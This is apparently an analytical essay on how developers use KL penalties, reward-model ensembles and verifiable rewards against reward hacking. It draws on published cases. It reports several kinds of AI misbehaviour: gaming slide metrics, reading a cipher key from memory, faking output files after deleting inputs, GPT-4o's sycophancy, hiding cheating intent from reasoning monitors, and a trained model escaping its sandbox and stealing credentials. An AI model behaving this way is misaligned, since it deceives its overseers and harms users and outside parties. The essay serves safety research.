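Poor implementation may explain part of the KL penalty's bad reputation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several ways of adding a KL term when training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the policy trained on its own fresh samples, versions with incorrect gradients could make training unstable, while those with correct gradients gave better results on both the kind of task used in training and other kinds.

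The same study found that a KL term can stabilize training on samples from older versions of the policy, which asynchronous systems like GLM-5's use. This agrees with TMax's finding that the penalty softened collapse. The study doesn't settle whether the lower reward in TMax came from the penalty itself or from how the team added it. Lambert notes that the software library TMax is built on puts the penalty directly into the loss, where it is easy to get the gradient wrong.

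The other argument concerns forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal studied how much of its earlier abilities a model loses when it learns a new task. Lambert reports that the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Among policies that solve the new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original model. The researchers traced this to training on the policy's own samples, which happens with or without a KL penalty.

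The forgetting study also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, averaging over the original model's responses rather than the new policy's. Suppose the original model answers in two styles equally often, and training reduces the probability of one to 0.1%. The penalty's KL divergence is 0.69 nats and would not exceed that even if the style disappeared completely. The study's divergence is 2.8 nats and would grow without limit as that probability approached zero. A penalty may therefore increase very little when the model loses an ability that the new task does not use.

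Lambert also cites *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models to follow directions through city streets. The training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

TMax's results also suggest that a model can keep other abilities without a KL penalty. After training on terminal tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Its score on AIME mathematics problems, attempted with access to a terminal, rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. But terminal training could plausibly improve both skills, so these gains are weak evidence about more distant abilities such as writing poetry.

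Moonshot and Zhipu both took other precautions against forgetting. For K2, Moonshot mixed hand-selected examples into reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's. GLM-5's developers trained it in stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation, and found that later stages could damage what it had learned earlier. They ended with a stage in which saved copies from earlier stages served as teachers. The reward for each token the policy wrote was

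log(π_teacher/π)

The average of this quantity over the policy's own samples is the negative KL divergence from the teacher. GLM-5's final stage therefore minimizes a KL divergence, although its developers had removed the KL penalty from reasoning training. Diogenes's research notes on K3, in *Kimi K3*, describe a similar sequence: Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one.

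This recovers lost abilities without constraining the policy while it learns. It offers less protection against reward hacking, because most of the teachers have been optimized against a reward. If a teacher learned an exploit, the final model will probably learn it too.

### Gaming a reward that a program checks

Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and thinks this is one reason the KL penalty plays a smaller role. DeepSeek's long R1-Zero run supports the first claim, although a program checks only what its developers thought to check.

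GLM-5's developers encountered this when they trained it to make presentation slides. Part of the reward came from measurements of the rendered page, such as whether the content fitted. The policy learned to cut off long text and manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without improving the slides. The developers changed the rendering software to prevent this. By the end of training, 92% of pages had the correct proportions, up from 40%, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

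TMax's tasks show how common such loopholes may be. In a later version of the paper, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review all 14,601 of their original training tasks:

| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests could pass incomplete work | 76.4% |
| The answer or the tests were visible to the model | 10.9% |
| The instructions contradicted the tests | 3.0% |
| No problem found | 7.7% |

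These are one model's judgments, and a policy won't necessarily exploit a weak test. But a reward that passes incomplete work in three-quarters of tasks is far from exact. The team used the same model to repair most of the tasks and dropped 1,036.

They also looked briefly for cheating by the trained 9-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark, and found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher by analysis but read the secret key from the program's memory, after calling this cheating in its reasoning. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. The benchmark's tests caught both, so neither received credit, but weaker tests in training might have rewarded them.

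Using several tests for one task works like a pessimistic ensemble. The task usually counts as solved only if the solution passes all of them, so the reward is the minimum of several scores, as in WCO. Adding tests makes this minimum harder to exploit only if they differ from the existing ones. A flawed solution still earns the full reward if every test misses the flaw, and pessimistic ensembles have the same weakness.

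### Rewards for tasks without a test

Moonshot and Zhipu still needed learned judgments for writing, conversation and other open-ended tasks. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, these judgments come mainly from K2 itself, which compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria called rubrics. Some rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write more for particular kinds of instruction.

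During training, Moonshot keeps updating K2's ability to judge, using problems with verifiable answers. Like the weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta, this updates the judge as the policy changes, but the correction doesn't come from new human comparisons. Learning to judge mathematics and code may improve K2's judgment in general, but it provides little direct evidence about whether a piece of writing is too long or too flattering.

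K2 also judges text from a policy with the same origins, so the judge and the policy are likely to share biases and miss the same errors. Researchers who build ensembles try to avoid this overlap. Moonshot added defences against particular exploits, including a penalty for responses over a length limit and a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another trained judge checks for factual claims that the supplied text does not support.

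Zhipu combined three kinds of reward for GLM-5's general training. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can write down. Reward models that output a score are consistent and make training efficient, but GLM-5's developers found them more vulnerable to hacking. Generative reward models, which use a language model to judge a response, are harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers also included responses by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to produce wordy, formulaic answers.

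GLM-5's training thus had several learned judgments of the same response, which is what a pessimistic ensemble needs. *GLM-5* describes blending them so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but doesn't mention lowering the reward when they disagree.

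## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and what closed developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published their KL coefficients in 2022, but their recent accounts of how they train released models are less specific. The clearest public example of a reward error in such a model is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew.

### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

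OpenAI first blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gives more detail about the training.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it does not report retraining the model without the new signal.

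Adding a signal to the reward can reverse which answers training favours, even if no individual score changes. The table gives made-up scores for three answers to a user who is proud of a bad business plan. The combined reward is the primary score plus a weight times the ratings score.

| Answer | Primary score | Ratings score | Combined, weight 0.3 | Combined, weight 0.6 | Minimum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
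| Noncommittal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | −1 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Honest and unwelcome | 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 |

The honest answer gets the highest reward at a weight of 0.3, and the flattering answer does at 0.6. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

### The tests that the update passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured what the update had trained the model to raise. OpenAI was checking the policy against something close to its proxy reward, in the terms of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

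None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern how it decides whether to launch a model. It would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and it would add tests for sycophancy. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI promised changes to the training itself only in its first account, where it wrote that it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, and refining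 its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Neither account mentions a KL penalty, a reference policy or a reward-model ensemble. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources, but doesn't name the algorithm or say which signals came from learned reward models.

### Would either defence have caught it?

Since OpenAI has not published the settings, any answer is an inference from how the two defences work.

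A stronger KL penalty would probably have reduced the flattery only by weakening the whole update. Suppose the reference policy flattered users in 10% of the relevant conversations and the new policy did so in 50%. The KL distance between them is only about 0.5 nats, so at InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 the penalty is 0.01 points. If flattery raises the reward by 0.2 points, as in the table, the optimal policy at that coefficient flatters almost always. Limiting flattery to 18% of those conversations requires a coefficient (β) of about 0.29, which would hold back a real improvement worth 0.2 points just as much.

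The KL distance would not have been a good warning sign either. Anthropic's early policies moved up to 100 nats from their starting model, and half a nat would not stand out in that total. The distance may also have been measured from the wrong model for this purpose. OpenAI still fine-tunes a base model before reinforcement learning, as it did for InstructGPT, so a KL penalty would normally measure drift from that fine-tuned model, not from the version of GPT-4o that people were using.

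Reward models in an ensemble trained on the same ratings would probably all have scored the flattering answers highly, much as the members of Google's ensembles shared errors. Some members might have scored those answers lower if OpenAI had trained them on ratings from different groups of users or on feedback that people gave weeks later, provided those ratings were less biased toward answers that agree with the user.

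OpenAI did have two signals that probably disagreed about flattery, because one had been restraining it and the other encouraged it. A weighted sum hides this disagreement, and taking the minimum would have exposed it. Under the minimum, the flattering answer in the table scores −1 and loses to the noncommittal answer, which scores 0. But the honest answer also scores −1, because the user dislikes it. A pessimistic rule across these two signals would therefore have discouraged unwelcome truths as well as flattery, so it would have needed at least as much care as choosing the right weight.

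The testers' doubts were the one warning before launch, and they came from people who were not trying to raise any of the scores.

### A reward for goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described another reward fault that had reached released models, this one behind a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's output.

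The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and the reward tended to be higher for outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. It also found many examples that mentioned creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and earlier models had probably written some of them.

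OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

The account does not discuss KL penalties or ensembles. A KL penalty would hardly have discouraged the change, since a rise of 175% from one response in 1,000 requires a KL distance of only about 0.001 nats. The feedback loop through the fine-tuning data also puts goblins into the fine-tuned model, so if a developer used that model as the reference, the penalty would pull the policy toward them.

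### What developers say about cheating on tests

The flattery and the goblins came from rewards for style and for what users like. John Schulman, who co-wrote the gold-reward-model study with Gao and Hilton, distinguishes such cases from automated grading. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thinks models can hack an automated grader but can only flatter or massage one that applies a loose rubric. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 about reward errors concerns automated graders.

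*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the outside tester METR, describes released models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task setup. When METR's researchers asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them.

OpenAI's main proposal was monitoring. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a second language model that reads the policy's written reasoning and flags plans to cheat, which the policy often states openly. Penalizing those thoughts in training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the policy to hide its intent, so OpenAI advises against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. That advice rules out subtracting the monitor's warnings from the reward the way a pessimistic ensemble subtracts disagreement.

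Held-out evaluations have a similar weakness if a model behaves well only because it expects a grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is

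grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader wants them − share when the leadership wants them

If the copies write compact loops 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points. A model that sides with the leadership has a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. In tests of honesty, whether a checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty affected a late checkpoint's behaviour much more than an early one's. The researchers recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as testing the finished model.

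Anthropic publishes long system cards, but their sections on training can be short. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on training data and process that covers data sources and filtering in some detail. It then describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in Claude's constitution, but does not specify an algorithm, reward model or KL coefficient. Later sections describe a review of the training data for reward hacking, lying and signs that the model was thinking about its grader. The card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers monitoring during training and separate tests for reward hacking.

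While investigating cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Some of the transcripts came from reinforcement learning environments. Højmark and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4.8 card, in which Anthropic reports that a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

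Google named weight-averaged reward models in its report on the open-weight Gemma 3, but this does not show what it uses for Gemini. NIST, the US standards agency, says frontier developers describe trying to detect and prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks.

Anthropic has also shown what can happen without those efforts. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made such attacks. The trained model seemed well behaved when no grader was apparent, so ordinary behavioural tests could easily miss the problem.

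One of the researchers concludes that developers will have to put a lot of work into attacking their own training environments to find loopholes, and into monitoring training transcripts. The third recommendation is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable, so that it does not learn to think of itself as a cheat. The aim is to limit what else the model learns from the hacking that gets through. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning in 2026.

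### Low hacking rates with no known cause

By late 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated much less than some competitors on at least one outside test. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker on December 1 that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

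The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% might be an accident, because with 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has a rate of 4%.

Other tests rank the developers differently. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, three earlier OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two earlier Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. On Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, two Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

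Nobody can attribute these rates to a particular training defence, because the models also differ in pretraining, environments, graders and safety training. Moonshot's model had a double-digit hacking rate, and Lambert reports that Kimi K3's recipe has no KL penalty. That would be evidence for the penalty only if the models with low rates were known to use one. A developer could also lower the rate by training directly against cheating, and a contributor to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a LessWrong discussion, says it is very unclear how far Anthropic does this.

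### The same hacks with and without a KL penalty

To isolate the effect of the KL penalty, researchers have to train the same model on the same tasks at several values of β. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute did this in March 2026 for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, while trying to reproduce a November 2025 study by Anthropic. Anthropic had found that models which learned to hack its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The group did not know the details of Anthropic's training system, so they built their own version with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

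Their programming tasks had three deliberate loopholes. A solution could end the program before the tests ran, define an object that counts as equal to everything, or rewrite the test report to show every test as passed. In one setting, the prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. The researchers trained four models in this setting with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack for most of these values. In further runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, with β up to 0.1, the model learned to hack faster when β was lower.

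As with flattery, a KL penalty of this size was probably too small to prevent the hacking. Going from hacking in 1% of attempts to hacking in all of them requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats. At β = 0.02, that subtracts about 0.09 points from the reward, while passing the tests earned four points. Rescaling the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, changes the exact comparison but not the conclusion.

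The penalty did seem to affect what the models wrote before they hacked. At β = 0.02, the two Olmo models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack anyway. Without the penalty, they more often mentioned the hack. This is possibly because a hack needs only a few lines of code, while the reasoning takes up most of the tokens. The penalty would then mainly keep the reasoning close to that of the reference model, which was trying to solve the problem.

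Golechha and colleagues write that the Anthropic paper does not describe this effect. They compared only a few runs and do not claim to have shown that the penalty causes it. If it does, a developer who adds a KL penalty to slow reward hacking would also make the hacking harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning, the kind of monitoring OpenAI recommends.

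## Evidence or convenience: the explanations compared across the cases

The table compares what developers have published about each system. "Not disclosed" means that the developer's account does not cover the point.

| System | KL penalty | Learned reward models | Fresh preference data | Early stopping | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, 2019 | Adaptive, or 0.03 to 0.1 | One | Yes, in the online runs | Not disclosed | No |
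| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | One | Some | Not disclosed | No |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 0.001 | One at a time | Roughly weekly | Not disclosed | No |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 0.005 or 0.01 | Two, for helpfulness and safety | Weekly | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Not disclosed | Several, averaged into one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 0.001, with a refreshed reference | Two, for helpfulness and safety | Not disclosed | Yes, for preference rewards | Yes |
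| DAPO and Magistral, 2025 | None | None | Not needed | Not disclosed | Yes, for every task |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Only toward the previous policy | The model judges its own responses | Judge retrained on checkable problems | Not disclosed | Yes |
| GLM-5, 2026 | None | Two kinds, blended with rules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |
| TMax, 2026 | None | None | Not needed | Best checkpoint kept | Yes, for every task |
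| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not disclosed | Several reward signals of undisclosed kinds | Yes, including users' ratings | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of these developers describes lowering a reward because several estimates of the same objective disagreed. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about the cases.

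### A judgment that ensembles add too little

Developers may have decided that an ensemble adds too little to a system that already has other defences. If so, we would expect some of them to have tested an ensemble alongside those defences, and to have been most interested in using one where the other defences were failing.

The evidence explanation fits Google best. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles alongside a KL penalty and got most of the gain from averaging the ensemble's rewards, and Google later released a model trained with averaged reward models. Meta also had a plausible reason to do without pessimistic ensembles, because it checked for overoptimization and found none.

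The dates are evidence against this explanation for the earlier systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published their recipes in 2022, and Coste and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the question when they published theirs in 2023. Any judgment before then must have rested on unpublished trials or intuition. Even later developers could not look up how much an ensemble adds when the reward model is retrained every week, because Coste and colleagues left that question open.

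Keeping the KL penalty was also no reason to reject an ensemble. Coste and colleagues got their best PPO results by using both.

Developers do not seem to have held the KL penalty to the same standard as ensembles. Anthropic kept it in 2022 despite doubting that it was needed. When DeepSeek saw reward hacking, it used its preference rewards for fewer steps, whereas a developer that added defences wherever the existing ones fell short might have tried an ensemble.

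### Habit and ready-made code

Developers may have kept using the KL penalty because it was already in the code. If so, we would expect to find that KL options came first and were on by default, that developers copied settings from earlier work, and that ensembles were hard to set up.

Open-source training libraries provide a partial test. Hugging Face's *ppo config* (2022), an older settings file from the company's TRL library, turns on adaptive KL control by default, with a starting coefficient of 0.2 and a target of 6 nats, the same target Ziegler and colleagues used for descriptive text. Lambert lists TRL's controller next to OpenAI's 2019 original and notes that Hugging Face deleted the TRL version in a later rewrite.

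Other choices also came from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues trace the practice of subtracting the KL penalty from the reward mainly to InstructGPT, and say the InstructGPT paper gave no formal justification for implementing it that way. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* (2025), a guide to another training library, verl, refers readers to the same paper for technical details of the library's KL options. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes settings for reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stages, including its KL coefficient of 0.001.

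The next table adds defaults from Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* and its *GRPO Trainer* for version 0.14, and from the guides to two more libraries, OpenRLHF (*RL Training Guide*) and Swift.

| Library and trainer | Default KL coefficient | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, older PPO trainer | Adaptive, starting at 0.2 | Settings record the name of one reward model |
| TRL, current PPO trainer | 0.05 | One reward model |
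| TRL, GRPO trainer 0.14 | 0.04 | Any number of models or functions, summed |
| TRL, GRPO trainer 0.22 and later | 0 | Any number of models or functions, summed |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | 0.01 | One reward model, a remote server or a custom function |
| verl, PPO | Off, or 0.001 if switched on | Not stated in the PPO guide |
| Swift, PPO | 0.05 | One reward model |

These numbers are poor evidence about the best coefficient. At a KL distance of 20 nats, a coefficient of 0.2 subtracts 4 points from the reward, while 0.001 subtracts 0.02. Some of the spread reflects different algorithms and reward scales, but the libraries did not converge on one value.

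Ensembles were not especially hard to set up. An older OpenRLHF README listed support for several reward models, which users could name in a comma-separated list. An early feature table, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, includes this support in a comparison with three other libraries. TRL's GRPO trainer already accepted several reward models in version 0.14 and summed their scores.

GRPO normalizes scores within each group, so summing the scores of five reward models gives the same advantages as averaging them, and any constant added to one model's scores cancels out. A TRL user could therefore train against the plain mean of an ensemble just by listing five reward models.

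Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalizing their variance requires a short custom function in TRL, because both of its built-in rules for combining rewards are sums. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the default adds the scores and then normalizes the total, while the alternative normalizes each model's scores within the group before adding them.

Whether raw scores are added directly or normalized first would matter in the example with five reward models, where answer B triggers an error in one model. Adding the raw scores gives B six points and A five. If the group contains only these two answers, normalizing first gives the models equal weight, and A wins because four of the five score it higher. Hugging Face took the normalizing option from a paper on combining several rewards, but it also limits the damage from one faulty model, though it would not help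 if all five made the same error.

The software thus made the KL penalty automatic and pessimism slightly inconvenient. That could affect a small team's choices, but it probably did not stop a company that can write its own training code. These libraries are also better evidence of what open developers do than of what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

The later removal of the KL penalty counts against pure inertia, since developers were evidently willing to drop an established setting once they thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. An early version of verl's *Config Explanation* left the KL loss off but included a comment telling GRPO users to turn it on. By contrast, TRL cut GRPO's default coefficient from 0.04 to zero between versions 0.14 and 0.22. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* for version 0.22, the maintainers explain that several recent studies had found the term inessential for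 GRPO and that leaving it out had become common practice. With a coefficient of zero, TRL also does not load the reference model, which saves memory and time. Mistral and Zhipu removed the penalty from their recipes too.

Habit may still help explain how the removal spread. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* reports 3 million downloads a month and says that a changed default immediately reached projects built on TRL, such as Unsloth and Axolotl. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the same default of zero, which applies even when the reward comes from a learned model. Someone who trains with GRPO against one reward model and keeps the default settings now has neither a KL penalty nor an ensemble.

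Developers may also have kept the KL distance in the code partly because it helps them monitor training. Lambert notes that practitioners watch it because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Monitoring the distance doesn't require a penalty, and Lambert shows a run that logs it with β at zero. TRL's GRPO trainer, however, logs it only when β is above zero.

There are few direct statements about why developers did not use ensembles, and most come from researchers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that ensembles of language-model reward models take a lot of compute and other resources, and they test designs that need less. The closest statement from a developer is in Google's WARM paper, which gives the memory and time needed to run an ensemble as a reason for averaging the models' weights. Lambert, who trains open models, reviews ways of regularizing training other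 than KL penalties and says that developers add most of them for one setup and drop them in the next generation. His examples include InstructGPT's pretraining text and a margin in Llama 2's reward-model loss, but no ensembles.

### A move to rewards that a program can check

If the main problem moved from learned rewards to verifiable ones, both KL penalties and pessimistic reward-model ensembles should have become less common where a program checks the answer, and stayed in use where a reward model still scores it.

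The libraries partly fit this prediction. OpenRLHF's general default for the KL coefficient is 0.01, but its standard recipe for mathematics with verifiable rewards uses 0.00001. For a policy 500 nats from its reference, the penalty is 5 points with the first coefficient and 0.005 with the second. TRL and Swift both use a coefficient of 0.05 for PPO with a learned reward model, while TRL's default for GRPO, the usual choice for reasoning, is zero. But Hugging Face has moved TRL's PPO trainer into an experimental part of the library, so its older default may remain only because nobody has revisited it.

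DeepSeek-V3.2's weaker penalty for mathematics is similar evidence, as are DAPO, Magistral and TMax. But developers do not always drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues keep the KL term and periodically reset the reference policy so that the term does not hold back performance. They interpret the results as evidence that the term still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable.

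The move to verifiable rewards also came too late to explain why developers passed over ensembles before 2025. From 2019 to 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta relied on learned reward models for RLHF and described no pessimistic ensembles. The move can explain why fewer developers would look for a better learned reward after 2025.

The move to verifiable rewards also did not remove the need for learned judgments. Moonshot and Zhipu both use them for open-ended tasks, where verifiable rewards give little protection, but Zhipu still removed the KL penalty. A developer concerned mainly about unreliable rewards might have kept the penalty or added pessimism for those tasks.

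### Ensembling in another form

Developers may instead have kept the useful part of ensembling and dropped the rest. If so, we would expect to find systems that combine the scores or parameters of several reward models without penalizing disagreement among them.

Gemma 3 is the clearest case, since weight averaging approximates the mean of an ensemble. GLM-5 comes fairly close because its developers blended two kinds of learned reward model that could score the same response.

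Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 fit less well, because their helpfulness and safety models measured different things and could not average out each other's errors. TRL's documentation gives a more extreme example of several rewards that do not form an ensemble, in which one function scores only mathematics problems and another scores only code. Each response gets one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

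It is unclear whether averaging kept the useful part, because the experiments had conflicting results. Pessimism had no consistent advantage over the mean in Google's tests, but it clearly did better in the Cambridge PPO runs. Google's choice agrees with its own researchers' evidence, but it also saved compute, so we can't tell from this case whether Google was following the evidence or choosing what was convenient.

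### What silence in a report can show

How much a missing ensemble means depends on how often developers mention the methods they use. Ten systems in the table used learned rewards or may have used them. Suppose that a quarter of developers of such systems used pessimistic ensembles. If each had a 90% chance of mentioning it, the chance of finding no mention in ten independent accounts would be

(1 − 0.25·0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 8%

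If each had only a 30% chance of mentioning it, the result would be about 46%. The real accounts are also not independent, because five of the ten come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The more detailed accounts are stronger evidence of whether a developer used an ensemble. OpenAI described the rewards it used for InstructGPT, Anthropic for its 2022 assistant, Meta for Llama 2 and DeepSeek for R1, so an unmentioned ensemble would contradict those descriptions. The accounts of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.1 provide almost no evidence either way, because they do not even name the training algorithm.

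Developers can also leave out methods they still use, as Google may have done with weight averaging in its account of Gemma 4.

Failed trials are even less likely to appear. Even the TMax team gave its trial of a small KL penalty only one sentence. A company that tried an ensemble and found no benefit would have had little reason to write about it. The published record would therefore look much the same whether developers had judged that ensembles add too little or had never tried one. A company with a successful ensemble might also keep it private.

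Problems with a reward often become public only after users notice them. OpenAI might never have described the reward signal based on user ratings if users had not noticed GPT-4o's flattery.

### Reasons not to adopt and evidence of failure

A developer can have good reasons not to use a pessimistic ensemble even if it works, such as extra memory, upkeep, a familiar codebase or a move to verifiable rewards. None of these is evidence that the ensemble would have produced a worse model. Evidence that ensembles fail has to come from experiments, such as Google's finding that they did not stop models from writing more of their answers as lists, or the later tests in which ensembles had no consistent advantage over a tuned KL penalty.

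Hugging Face's reasons for setting GRPO's KL coefficient to zero include both evidence and convenience. The studies it cites are evidence that training can succeed without the KL term, and omitting the term saves memory. One of those studies, DAPO, used only verifiable rewards, so it provides little evidence about removing the penalty when the reward is a learned model.

Adoption is weak evidence too, as Anthropic's doubts about its own KL penalty show.

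OpenAI was well placed to compare a single reward model with an ensemble in 2022, because it had already trained several reward models to check how well they generalized to new labelers. The results were a reasonable argument for using one reward model, but they did not show how training InstructGPT against the lowest of several scores would have turned out.
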